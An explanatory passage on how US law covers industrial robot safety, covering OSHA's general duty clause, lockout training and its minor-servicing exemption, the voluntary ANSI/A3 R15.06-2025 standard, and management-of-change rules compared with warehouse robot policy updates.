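The United States has no federal safety regulation specifically for industrial robots. OSHA relies on its general rules for guarding machines and controlling hazardous energy, and on the "general duty clause" of the law that created it. That clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA's technical manual also has a chapter on robot systems, but it is guidance and creates no new duties.

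The lockout rule contains the most specific duties to inform workers. Employers must generally write down how to isolate each machine from its sources of energy, and train the people who do it to recognise those sources. They must retrain these workers when a change in equipment creates a new hazard. A new gripper that stores energy in a spring would require retraining, but a new picking policy would require it only if it made the arm more dangerous to the people who service it.

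The lockout rule exempts minor servicing during normal production if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. An employer might use this exception for clearing frequent small jams. But it would not apply if someone has bypassed the switch on a gate and a worker reaches past it, because the worker isn't effectively protected.

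The main American robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is the national adoption of ISO 10218, so robots designed for Europe and America can share most of their safety functions. When the industry association A3 published the standard, it also announced a third part for companies that use robots, which ISO 10218 doesn't have. The standard is voluntary, but OSHA can cite it as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

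In US plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals, OSHA requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to equipment, technology and procedures, except when a part is replaced with an equivalent one. Employers must inform and train the affected operators, maintenance staff and contractors before restarting the changed part of the process. No similar federal rule requires a warehouse to tell a crew chief about a new policy before a robot arm starts using it.
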